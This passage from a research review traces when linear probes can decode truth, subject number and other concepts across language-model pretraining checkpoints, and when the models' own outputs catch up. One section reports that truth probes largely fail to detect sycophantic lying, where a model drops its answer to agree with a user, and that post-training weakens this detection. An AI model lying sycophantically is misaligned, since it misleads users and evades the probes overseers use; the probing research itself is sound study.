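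This contrast is much sharper than those for moral vocabulary or engineering sketches, where untrained networks already achieved part of the trained networks' performance. The neural network scored only 0.52 on the random model, so the information did not seem to be present in non-linear form either. The control covers one topic and one layer, but its result is as expected for a property that the words alone do not reveal.

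### Later training and more labels in OLMo-3

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured the truth of single statements with far more data. They turned a public database of facts into 1.15 million short sentences covering 37 relations, such as birthplaces and political parties. Each true sentence has a false twin whose answer is true of someone else. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true. In its false twin, he served in the Marine Corps.

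Wu and Wei kept the relations in the test set out of the probe's training data, so to score well the probe had to find a signal that carried over to new kinds of fact, such as who is married to whom. In a few test sentences, spelling reveals the answer, since a person's given name often appears inside the full name. A simple text classifier reached an AUC of 0.85 on the given-name relation.

Probe error is 1 minus AUC, so chance is 0.5 and lower is better. The table shows the error with a million labels at several stages of OLMo-3's training. Stage 1 is the main pretraining run, and stage 2 is a much shorter run that follows it.

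| Model | Early checkpoint | End of stage 1 | End of stage 2 | Released base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.286 (step 10,000, 42 billion tokens) | 0.151 | 0.105 | 0.111 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0.177 (step 15,000, 126 billion tokens) | 0.103 | not measured | 0.072 |

The 7B model had already passed an AUC of 0.70 at the earliest checkpoint Wu and Wei examined, at 42 billion tokens, where its error of 0.286 corresponds to an AUC of 0.71. Pythia-6.9B had an AUC of 0.75 after the same number of tokens. The tasks differ too much for the similarity in AUC to mean much, but in both models a probe could decode truth moderately well by that point, and the scores kept improving long afterwards.

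During stage 1, each doubling of training cut the error by about 9% on average in both models. Stage 2 added only about 3% to the 7B model's step count, which at the earlier rate would have lowered the error by less than 1%, but the error fell by 30%. The amount of text cannot explain a drop that large, so the cause is probably the change in training data or in the learning rate.

The number of labels matters as much as the checkpoint. On the released 7B model, the probe's error was 0.111 with a million labels but about 0.21 with a thousand. If the onset of truth is defined as the first checkpoint with an AUC of at least 0.80, the 7B model reaches it during stage 1 with a million labels, but with a thousand, even the released model reaches only 0.79 and so has no onset.

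Wu and Wei fitted a curve that shows how far this effect can go. For a single model it has the form

E(D) = E_min + (0.5 − E_min) / (1 + (D/D₀)^g)

where D is the number of labels and E_min is the error with a very large number of them. D₀ is the number of labels that brings the probe halfway from chance to E_min, and g sets how gradually the error falls. Their constants for the released OLMo-3 7B give a D₀ of about 200 and a g of about 0.6. With 300 labels, the predicted error is therefore 0.28. That is almost exactly the error of the million-label probe at step 10,000. Many probing datasets contain only a few hundred sentences, and with so few, a probe on a finished model can look like a much better-trained probe on a checkpoint from the first 1% of pretraining.

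Larger models need fewer labels. In the Qwen2.5 family, D₀ fell from 1,788 labels at 0.5 billion parameters to 15 at 72 billion. Post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant, helped most when labels were scarce. It lowered OLMo-3 7B's error from 0.21 to between 0.14 and 0.16 with a thousand labels, but only from 0.111 to 0.096 with a million. Post-training seems to have made truth easier for a probe to find more than it improved the accuracy a probe could eventually reach. Ease of finding is close to salience, but salience also depends on competing features, most of which these matched pairs remove.

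### Why predicting text could reward tracking truth

Pretraining data doesn't come with labels for which sentences are true, so some other pressure must make truth linearly decodable. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, which they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say later that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

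They looked for this clustering in MAVEN-FACT, a collection of news articles with labels for how certain each reported event is. Among 71,274 events labelled as certain, 2.1% were "certain-false". Two events from the same article were both certain-false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected if the labels were independent. This supports the hypothesis only weakly, because "certain-false" marks an event that the text presents as not having happened. An accurate report that two companies did not merge would count, so the figures may show that denials cluster rather than falsehoods.

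Better support comes from how a fully trained model responds to false statements. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a sentence to complete after either two true or two false sentences of the same kind. The probability of the correct answer was about 4.5 times higher after the true sentences than after the false ones. Steering the model at layer 11 with a truthfulness vector, built the same way as Qian and colleagues', tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. So in this model the direction that separates true from false can also change the output.

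To find out whether co-occurrence is enough to produce a linear truth signal, they trained small transformers on an artificial language with no other clue to truth. Every sequence has four tokens:

x, y, x′, y′

Here x and x′ are subjects, such as "capital of France", and y and y′ are answers, such as "Paris". Each subject x has one correct answer, g(x). A single hidden variable determines how both answers in a sequence are chosen. With probability ρ, both are correct; otherwise, both are drawn at random from the list of answers. The first pair therefore indicates whether the second answer will be correct.

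An example with 512 possible answers and ρ = 0.5 shows the value of that information. A model that has memorised every fact and also tracks whether the sequence is true can predict the second answer with certainty on true sequences, so its loss there is 0 bits. On false sequences, all 512 answers are equally likely, so its loss is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. The average loss is 4.5 bits.

A model that has memorised the facts but ignores the first pair must use the same prediction for every sequence. Its best choice is to put about half its probability on the memorised answer and spread the rest evenly, which costs 5.49 bits on average. Tracking truth therefore saves 0.99 bits. As the number of answers grows, the saving approaches the binary entropy of ρ:

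H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The entropy of whether a sequence is true is 1 bit when half of sequences are true (ρ = 0.5) and about 0.08 bits when 99% are (ρ = 0.99). At 99%, checking whether a sequence is true does little to improve a model's predictions, because the memorised answer is almost always right.

### How a one-layer model computes truth

The main experiment used ρ = 0.99, the setting with the small reward. The model had a single attention layer, in which each token draws on earlier ones, and it learned 512 facts. It recalled over 99% of the answers in true sequences within about 1,000 training batches. At that point it also gave the memorised answer a probability near 1 in false sequences, where that answer was nearly always wrong.

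A linear probe could not separate true from false sequences until much later, when it abruptly became able to at around 7,500 batches, or about a million examples. At roughly the same time, the model began to assign less probability to the memorised answer in false sequences, so it was using the distinction.

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a simpler version, where every subject and answer has its own coordinate in the hidden state and attention gives all earlier tokens equal weight. After training, the two tokens of a pair make opposite contributions:

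- The subject "capital of France" subtracts 1 from its own coordinate and adds 1 to the coordinate for its correct answer, "Paris".
- The answer "Paris" adds 1 to the coordinate for the subject it belongs to, "capital of France", and subtracts 1 from its own.
- The answer "Rome" adds 1 to the coordinate for "capital of Italy" and subtracts 1 from its own.

When "Paris" follows "capital of France", all the contributions cancel, but when "Rome" follows it, four coordinates remain at +1 or −1. In general, the subject's contributions have coefficients α₁ and β₁, and the answer's have α₂ and β₂. The squared length of the hidden state is larger in the false case by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂, which equals 4 here because all four coefficients are 1.

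The hidden state at the answer also contains a 1 for the answer token and a 1 for its position. The state's squared length is therefore 2 in a true pair and 2 + 4 = 6 in a false one. The position coordinate is 1 in both cases, so it cannot yet distinguish true pairs from false ones.

Normalization then divides the whole vector by its length. The position coordinate becomes 1/√2 = 0.71 in a true pair and 1/√6 = 0.41 in a false one. A probe that uses only this coordinate, with a cut-off at 0.56, now classifies every pair correctly. These values hold if attention adds the two contributions. If it averages them, the false pair's squared length is 3 and its coordinate is 0.58, still well below 0.71.

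Without normalization, no linear probe could separate the true pairs from the false ones. For example, the hidden states of the true pairs France–Paris and Italy–Rome have the same sum as those of the false pairs France–Rome and Italy–Paris. This is because both sums contain the same tokens and positions, and the leftover coordinates of the two false pairs cancel. If a linear probe scored both true pairs above its cut-off and both false pairs below it, the sums would have to differ.

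Normalization also improves the prediction. After a true pair, it divides by a smaller length, which leaves larger scores for the possible next tokens and concentrates the probability on the memorised answer. After a false pair, the scores are smaller and the probability spreads out. The probe can detect this difference in length, and training favors keeping it because it improves the prediction.

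On this account, recall comes first because the model detects a false pair by comparing the answer it finds with the one it has learned to expect. In a simplified setting, Ravfogel and colleagues proved that three very large training steps are enough to build the structure. The first links each subject to its answer. The second makes the subject subtract itself. The third, which trains the model to predict the second answer in a sequence, adds the contributions of the answer tokens.

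The proof also complicates the co-occurrence hypothesis, because it holds even at ρ = 1, when the training data contains no false sequences and the model gains nothing by tracking truth. In the simplest model, the truth signal can therefore be a by-product of learning the facts. But models that also learn where to direct their attention learned to ignore the first pair at ρ = 1, and no truth signal formed. At ρ = 0.999 the signal still formed, though later than at lower values, even though it saved only 0.01 bits. Co-occurrence seems to matter because it trains such models to keep attending to the first pair.

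In a more realistic setting, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers with 2, 5 or 9 layers on pairs of ordinary English sentences from CounterFact, either both true or both false. The models again learned to recall facts quickly and developed a linear truth signal later, but they varied widely in how long they took to lower the probability of the memorised answer in false sequences. Each model was trained on only one kind of fact, so the experiment does not show whether a signal learned from facts about birthplaces would also work for facts about employers.

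### Where Pythia departs from the small model

In Pythia, as in the small model, recall developed before the truth signal, but the two phases overlapped. Pythia's recall was halfway from chance (0) to its final value at about step 5,000, and its probe AUC was halfway from chance (0.5) to its final value at about step 10,000, twice as late. In the small model, the truth signal took more than seven times as long as recall to reach its halfway point. Pythia's probe AUC began to rise while the model still recalled fewer than a quarter of the facts, and both measures then rose together for most of the run.

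Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this overlap arises because new facts keep appearing in Pythia's training data throughout pretraining, whereas the small model is trained on all its facts from the start. If each fact went through the two phases at a different time, the average over thousands of facts would look like a smooth, overlapping rise. Researchers could test this by grouping facts by the checkpoint at which Pythia first recalls them and running the probe on each group. A delay between the phases within every group would support the two-phase account, while no delay would suggest that Pythia learns truth in some other way.

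The mechanism has even less support. In the small model, the linear signal appears exactly at the normalization step, but Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalization produces it in Pythia-6.9B, where the signal grew gradually over many layers. Unlike the small model, Pythia also has many attention heads per layer and large feed-forward blocks, which give it many other ways to compare an expected answer with the one in the text.

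Real text also contains clues to truth that the artificial language lacks. An encyclopedia and a conspiracy forum differ in style as well as accuracy, so a model could learn to associate style with reliability before it learns many facts. The CounterFact inputs have a uniform style, which makes such clues less useful to the probe, but style may still have shaped the model's representation of truth. A linear truth signal arose in the small model without any clues from style, but we can't infer from this how much of the signal in a large model arose the same way.

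In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect evidence that fully trained models use some of the same internal computation to represent truth and to predict the next token. They traced which internal features of Gemma-2-2B feed a concept probe and which feed the next-token prediction, then removed the features that fed only the probe. For toxicity, this cut the average probe score by 60% and never changed the predicted token. For truthfulness, it cut the score by 29% and changed the token in a quarter of cases. The co-occurrence hypothesis requires a truth signal that helps prediction, and such a signal could produce this overlap. But in Llama-3.2-1B, the same removal had almost no effect on either the truth score or the prediction, so the result may be specific to one model or layer.

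### One truth direction or several

Identifying the checkpoint at which truth becomes linearly decodable assumes that truth is a single concept. A probe trained on statements about cities might find a direction that separates true from false only for cities, or only for sentences without "not". Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions of the same statements. They counted any AUC above 0.5, the chance level, as a success, which is a low bar.

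| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, but their choice of layer may explain part of the pattern. They probed each model at one layer, which was layer 12 of 32 in the 8B model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that layer 12 falls in the middle of a transition.

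Probes trained on affirmative sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means they systematically ranked false sentences above true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained on affirmative sentences worked on negated ones too.

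Poulis and colleagues infer that early layers capture surface features of the sentence. More specifically, these layers may represent whether the city and the country match. A match makes an affirmative sentence true and a negated one false, so a probe for matching would produce this reversal. The one-layer model also computes a match between subject and answer, and it has no mechanism for handling the word "not". The signal that looks like truth in early layers, and perhaps early in pretraining, may be only this match.

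How easily truth can be decoded also depends on the task. For statements that require one or two remembered facts, probes were almost perfect in the early to middle layers. For arithmetic such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", and for statements that count how many of five or six cities are in a given country, a readable signal emerged only in later layers. Probes also transferred poorly to statements that took several steps to check. A checkpoint could therefore pass any reasonable threshold on simple facts but show no truth signal for arithmetic.

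Probes transfer much better between topics of similar difficulty. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but they failed (AUC about 0.55) on sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so there is a direction that works for all of them, but training on one kind of truth does not find it.

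Ying and colleagues then separated general directions from narrow ones. They trained a probe on all the kinds of truth, removed its direction from the hidden states, and repeated the process. Each of the first five directions worked across every kind. After they removed four such directions, a probe trained on a single kind of truth still classified that kind accurately, but its accuracy fell towards chance on the rest. The hidden states therefore contain both general and specific signals, and a probe trained on one topic probably picks up a mixture of the two.

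Their explanation of which probes transfer rests on a similarity measure that adjusts for how the test data vary:

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data's hidden states. The measure predicted transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine between the weights. This close fit is not very surprising, because the measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe separates those data well, another that gives nearly the same scores will too. The result does show that a small ordinary cosine is poor evidence that two probes detect different things.

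Post-training also changes how the directions relate to each other. Probes trained on ordinary truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUC of 0.74 in the base 70B model but only 0.62 in the post-trained version, and the 8B model showed a similar drop. A probe trained on a pretraining checkpoint may therefore detect cases that the same kind of probe misses in the post-trained model.

None of these three studies followed the directions through pretraining, so the order in which narrow and general ones form remains unmeasured. Wu and Wei come closest to measuring it. They always tested the probe on relations it had not been trained on, so its AUC of 0.71 in OLMo-3 7B after 42 billion tokens already reflects some transfer between topics. But their statements are all affirmative, so the probe could do equally well using a signal for matching instead of one for truth.

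The model may also make little use of a general direction. Ying and colleagues found that shifting hidden states along the narrow directions increased the model's preference for correct over incorrect answers, while shifting them along the general direction slightly worsened its answers.

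## What checkpoints encode before they can say it

Many studies date an ability by the first checkpoint that answers correctly, without fitting a probe. Ravfogel and colleagues dated factual recall this way when they found that it preceded the truth signal in Pythia-6.9B. Such dates can be too late, because a hidden state affects the answer only through the readout, which is also still changing early in pretraining.

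Experimenters usually give the strong student a new output layer when training it on weak labels, so a checkpoint could learn from those labels even while its own answers are no better than guesses.

### Three ways to change an answer

The readout has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of the hidden state h and that token's row w. *Learning to Read Out* splits the change in a token's score between two checkpoints into three terms:

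Δℓ = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

Here h and w are the values at the earlier checkpoint, and Δ marks the change since then. Δh·w is the effect of the change in hidden state with the old readout, and h·Δw is the effect of the change in readout with the old hidden state. The last term, Δh·Δw, is nonzero only if both have changed.

Take the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are" rather than "is". The model's choice depends on d, the row for "are" minus the row for "is". If h·d is positive, "are" gets the higher score. Suppose that hidden states have only three numbers, that plural subjects give (1, 0, 0) and singular ones (−1, 0, 0), and that d is (0, 1, 0). Then h·d is 0 in both cases and the model cannot choose, although a probe that reads the first number is always right. Any of these changes would fix the answers:

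- The readout changes, so that d becomes (1, 1, 0).
- The hidden states change to (1, 1, 0) for plural subjects and (−1, −1, 0) for singular ones.
- The hidden states change to (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −1), and d changes to (0, 1, 1). Neither change would have helped without the other.

In all three cases, h·d becomes 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. Accuracy jumps by the same amount in each, so you can't tell from the answers alone which change caused it.

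### Subject number in Pythia

To separate availability from native expression, *Learning to Read Out* compares a linear probe on the last hidden state with the model's own choice between two words. Its simplest test has 320 prompts like the one about the keys. The probe has to tell singular subjects from plural ones when the nouns were not in its training data.

The table shows accuracy at step 512, after about 1.1 billion tokens, and how the answers developed afterwards. "Swapped readout" is the accuracy of the same hidden states with a readout from another checkpoint.

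| Model and task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Answers, step 512 | Swapped readout, step 512 | Answers, step 2,000 | Answers, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, simple agreement | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6.9B, agreement with varied nouns and verbs | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 6.9B, "himself" or "herself" | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
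| 1B, simple agreement | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1B, agreement across a relative clause | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

On simple agreement, the probe was nearly perfect while the answers were at chance, but the gap closed quickly. In the 6.9B model, the answers had improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint in this comparison. For "himself" and "herself", the probe and the answers improved together, so there was little gap.

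A score of exactly 50% probably doesn't mean that the model answered at random. Half of the subjects are plural, so a model that always favours "is" scores 50%, even if the gap between its scores for "is" and "are" narrows after plural subjects. This is the misplaced cut-off that makes accuracy differ from AUC, so accuracy alone cannot show whether the scores at step 512 carried some information about the subject. The 22% on relative clauses, such as "The author that admires the senators", also suggests a systematic error, perhaps matching the verb to the nearest noun.

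Some gaps remained in the finished 6.9B model. The probe was perfect on relative clauses of this kind, but only 75% of the model's answers were right. The gaps were larger for comparing numbers, where at most 63% of answers were right. But on that task the probe had scored 86% or more on the untrained model, probably because it learned a value for each number token, so its success does not show that the model had compared the numbers.

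*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) found the same order in a different setting. On all eight of its tasks, a probe could extract the correct output token at checkpoints where the model could not yet produce it.

### When the readout takes shape

*Learning to Read Out* also dates the development of the readout itself. The researchers fitted one shared set of directions to every row of the readout at 32 checkpoints, so that each row can be rebuilt from a few of them. They then measured six kinds of change in these directions, such as how far they rotate and how much they vary in strength, and looked for the period when the changes coincide.

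In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, changes in the six measures coincided most between step 512 and about step 1,600, or roughly 1.1 to 3.4 billion tokens (0.4% to 1.1% of pretraining). They coincided more than in nearly all comparisons that randomly shifted the measures in time. The period is less certain for the 6.9B model, because only 222 of 400 resamples of its directions gave the same period, while 134 gave steps 9,000 to 28,000. In OLMo-2 7B, the changes coincided most between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but not clearly more than expected by chance.

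During this early stage, the readout also comes to group words by meaning. The researchers tested 35 broad categories, such as nouns for animals, from the dictionary database WordNet. By step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, a linear classifier could pick out the members of each category from their readout rows. Most of the improvement came between steps 128 and 1,000, so it began before the period of combined change.

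### Swapping readouts between checkpoints

A readout swap keeps a hidden state fixed and scores it with another checkpoint's readout, which isolates the h·Δw term in the formula. If a later readout gets the right answer from an early hidden state, the early readout was preventing the model from giving that answer. If no readout gets it, the hidden state also had to change.

On simple agreement at step 512, no intermediate readout beat chance. The sweep left out the final readout, but unless that one would have done better, a slow readout cannot fully explain the gap in the table. The hidden states distinguished singular from plural subjects, but not yet in a form that any tested readout could convert into a correct choice between "is" and "are". This result is better evidence that a concept becomes available before the model can express it than that the readout causes the delay.

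Swapping in a later checkpoint's readout gives clearer evidence that the readout lags behind the hidden states in ordinary next-word prediction. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, applying the step-1,000 readout to Pythia-1B's step-256 hidden states lowered the prediction loss by 1.50 nats, which makes the correct token about 4.5 times as probable on a typical prediction. For step-512 hidden states, the loss fell by 0.15 nats, or a factor of about 1.16 in probability.

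But most of this text was not English, while Pythia's training text was about 97% English. On the English portion, the best swap gained only 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512, and the step-1,000 readout made step-256 predictions worse. The large average gain came mostly from languages the model had rarely seen.

The final readout seemed to help much more with subject-verb agreement. Replacing the model's own readout with the final one raised the accuracy of Pythia-1B's step-1,000 hidden states from 80.0% to 92.5%. For example, it changed the preferred next word after "The keys to the cabinet" from "is" to "are".

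Some of the difference between two readouts may be a rotation that doesn't affect the model's predictions, because every score would stay the same if training rotated all hidden states and readout rows together. The researchers therefore rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible and repeated the test. Accuracy fell to 56.6%, well below the accuracy of the model's own readout.

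The gain thus depends on the orientation of the final readout. The rotation itself may also have caused the drop, since it fits the whole vocabulary and may have turned the difference between "is" and "are" away from the direction that carries subject number. Either way, the jump to 92.5% is weak evidence that the early readout was the problem. The gains in next-word prediction at steps 256 and 512 remained after the same correction.

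By step 1,000, the model's own readout was already using subject number. Eight directions contributed most to correct answers under the final readout. Removing them from the step-1,000 hidden states took away at most 1% of each hidden state's length, but accuracy under the model's own readout fell from 78.1% to 50.0%.

### Changing only the readout's learning rate

Swaps compare finished checkpoints, so they cannot show what would have happened if the readout had developed faster. To test this, *Learning to Read Out* trained small models (31 million parameters) on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data. All the models started with the same weights and saw the same text in the same order. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the readout's weights.

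| Readout learning rate | Step at which a typical readout direction peaks | Step of fastest change in strength | Gap closed by step | Final loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter of normal | 128 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 3.41 |
| Normal | 64 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3.38 |
| Four times normal | 32 | 512 | 1,024 | 3.37 |

In runs with a faster readout, the readout developed earlier and the model's answers caught up with the probe sooner. In the slowest run, applying the step-512 readout to step-256 hidden states lowered the loss by 0.91 nats, while in the fastest run each checkpoint's own readout gave the lowest loss. After 0.27 billion tokens, the fastest run's loss was 2.08 nats lower than the slowest run's, but their final losses were within 0.04 nats of each other.

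A fourth run halved the warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises to its maximum. The readout developed on the same schedule, but the early gap between the probe and the answers became somewhat smaller.

These runs are the best evidence that the readout's own learning speed affects when information reaches the output, but there was only one run per condition. The readout holds about 42% of the weights in these small models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may matter less in larger ones. A faster-learning readout also changes the training signal to the other layers, so the hidden states differed between runs too.

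The gap in these runs concerns how common the next word is, in four frequency classes, not subject number or any other labeled concept. From step 2,048, the model's answers were more accurate than the probe's, so the probe missed some of the available information.

The agreement tests on the larger models have a different limit, because they compare only two words. In the finished Pythia-6.9B, the correct verb was more likely than the incorrect one on 75% of the relative-clause prompts, but it was never the model's most likely next token. Native expression in this sense therefore doesn't mean the model would usually produce the correct verb when generating text freely.

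### Finding an altered sentence in OLMo-3 32B

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* reports a much longer delay between when a probe succeeds and when the model answers correctly. The researchers gave OLMo-3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the hidden states of every token in one of them, and asked the model which sentence had been altered. They took the highest-scoring digit from 1 to 9 as the model's answer. They also trained a probe to identify the altered sentence from the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

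| Stage of training | Probe | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Chance is one in nine, or 11.1%. Each set of sentences appeared nine times, with a different sentence altered each time, so a model that always gave the same digit would also score exactly 11.1%. As with "is" and "are", an early default answer could hide any smaller differences in the scores.

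The information was partly available before any training. At step 0 the probe scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled its labels. A large disturbance leaves traces in later tokens even in a random network. With a vector a quarter as long, a probe scored 18.3% on the untrained network and 76.9% after 8.4 billion tokens of training, so early pretraining made the location much easier to read.

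This delay is weak evidence about the readout. The probe read the hidden state after layer 24 of a 64-layer model (numbered from 0), so 39 more layers and the readout lay between the probe and the answer. The probe was also trained on 288 labelled trials, while the model had to infer from the prompt alone what "altered" meant and which digit to give. The researchers chose the main setting after seeing results from many, and it was the one where the released model answered best. With the vector added at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model answered correctly only 37.7% of the time, while the probe scored 83.1%.

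### Errors on which the probe is right

The third comparison uses information given in the prompt. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia-1.4B a list of six names, each paired with a task, followed by distracting text, and then asked which task went with one of the names. They counted how often a probe identified the right task when the model's answer was wrong.

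At step 1,000, the model was wrong on 330 of 400 trials. The probe identified the correct task from the model's hidden states on 23% of those trials, compared with 17% for picking one of the six listed tasks at random. By the end of pretraining, the model still made 272 errors, but the probe identified the correct task on 83% of them.

The probe improved faster than the answers and reached a higher level, but it did not clearly start to succeed first. In a second implementation, Ravulapalli and Chadha estimated that the answers began to succeed about 15% later than the probe in training steps, with an interval from slightly earlier to about 63% later. The probe's onset is hard to date because the probe already beat random guessing at the first checkpoint.

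They also tested whether the information could affect the answer. On each error, they pushed the hidden state away from the model's answer and towards the correct task, the task the probe predicted, or a random direction of the same length. They then ran the remaining layers.

| Step | Errors | Repaired with correct target | Repaired with probe's target | Repaired with random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
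| 1,000 | 324 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 8,000 | 298 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| 143,000 | 271 | 89% | 64% | 8% |

At step 8,000, after about 17 billion tokens, an artificial push towards the correct task led the later layers to the correct answer in 80% of cases. Yet in the earlier count of errors, the probe was right on only 23% at that step. The route to the output therefore seems to have been ready before the information was reliably available, the reverse of what happened with subject number. But a strong push may work along a route that the model does not normally use, and the researchers chose a different layer at each checkpoint.

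When a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, the readout may still have preserved the information. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a simple example. Suppose there are two possible answers. The first always gets a score of 0, and the second gets −2 when the first is correct and −1 when the second is. The model always chooses the first answer, but the correct one can always be determined from its scores.

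To test whether the readout loses information about the answer, they trained one classifier on the last hidden state and another on the scores of the 25 candidate tasks. On the cases the finished model got wrong, the hidden-state classifier was right 14.0% of the time and the score classifier 18.1%, with no detectable difference in their losses. This provides no evidence that the readout loses information. The test is weak, though, because each classifier had only 20 training examples per task and faced prompts with new wording, and neither did well.

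### One fact in six question formats

So far, each task has had one format. But a model might answer a question correctly in one format and fail in another, so the checkpoint at which it counts as knowing a fact depends on how the question is asked. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tracked 230 facts across 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, from pretraining to the instruction-tuned model. The facts were about subjects such as capitals, company headquarters and the instruments people play.

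They asked for each fact in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice and judging a statement as true or false. A fact counted as available in a format once the average probability of its correct answer, adjusted for guessing, exceeded 0.6. If the model draws on one shared store of facts, then a fact should be usable in a new format as soon as two conditions hold: the model can retrieve it in some other format, and it has learned to handle the new one. In symbols, for a fact f and a task format t,

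E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other formats), E(t))

where E(f, t) is the checkpoint at which the fact becomes available in that format, E(f, other formats) is the earliest at which it does so in any other, and E(t) is the checkpoint at which the model can handle the format at all.

The prediction failed in 47.9% of 1,031 cases for the 7B model and in 50.3% of cases for the 32B model. Changing the probability threshold left the 7B failure rate close to half, but a threshold of 0.8 lowered the 32B rate to 33.5%.

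These percentages probably overstate how separate the formats are. Elhelo and colleagues treated the model as able to handle a format once it could retrieve 25% of the facts in it. Up to three quarters of the facts could still be irretrievable at that point, and a fact that became retrievable one checkpoint later would count as a failure.

Leaving aside true-or-false judgements, facts that a model could already produce, as in filling in a blank, became available in other formats on time in 40% to 90% of cases, compared with 3% to 42% for facts it could only recognise, as in multiple choice. Recognition needs less knowledge, since a model can rule out wrong options without being able to name the answer.

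Elhelo and colleagues found further evidence of separation in finished models. In OLMo-2 7B, they located small groups of internal components for individual facts about official languages, with a different group for each format. Switching off a group reduced accuracy on its fact in its format by 29% to 89%, but changed performance on the same fact in other formats by no more than 8%. They used no linear probes, so their results do not show whether the hidden states contain one signal for a fact, which the model uses differently in each format, or several signals.

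### What fine-tuning and image models revealed in 2024

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompts miss. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and compared two ways to test them. They either prompted each checkpoint with a few examples or trained it on the task first. They described performance with a curve that is flat at first and then rises:

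performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, which falls as the model improves. E is the loss at which performance starts to rise, B is the performance before that point, and A sets the slope. Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems or general-knowledge questions raised E, so less capable checkpoints began to succeed. More training examples raised E further.

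They used this pattern to predict when prompting would begin to work. They took 3B checkpoints that still performed at or near chance when prompted, fine-tuned them on different amounts of data, and extrapolated to the handful of examples in a prompt. On all four tasks, the predicted E was within 0.1 nats of the value they later measured on larger models. On two of the tasks, they could make the prediction with about a quarter of the compute that the first successful model needed.

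Snell and colleagues did not know why the shift occurs. Fine-tuning might elicit an ability the model already has, or it might instead speed up a change the model has yet to undergo.

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) separated these possibilities more cleanly in a small image generator. They trained it on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for a small blue one, which it had never seen. With an ordinary prompt, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. When they directly changed the internal signal for colour or size, or exaggerated the requested colour, all five runs succeeded from about step 6,000.

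No weights changed in these tests, so the model must already have been able to combine the two concepts. The obstacle was in how it processed the prompt. When Park and colleagues replaced the prompt-processing module in earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of a successful run, ordinary prompts began to work at about the same stage as the direct interventions. In a test with photographs of faces, direct intervention could produce a woman in a hat from about 500,000 steps, but prompting for one did not work within 2 million.

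Later studies suggest that the answer to Snell and colleagues' question depends on the ability. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) supports elicitation. It fine-tuned pretrained models on half of the subjects they had learned about, in a prompt format they had previously handled badly. The models could then use that format to recall information about the other half, which they could only have learned in pretraining.

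*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found a case where earlier checkpoints lacked part of the computation. Its models acquired abilities abruptly when they learned which tokens to attend to, and the step at which this happened varied with their starting weights. Copying the learned attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint produced the ability there. Training a new readout on such a checkpoint would not be enough to elicit the ability, but fine-tuning all the weights might teach the missing pattern.

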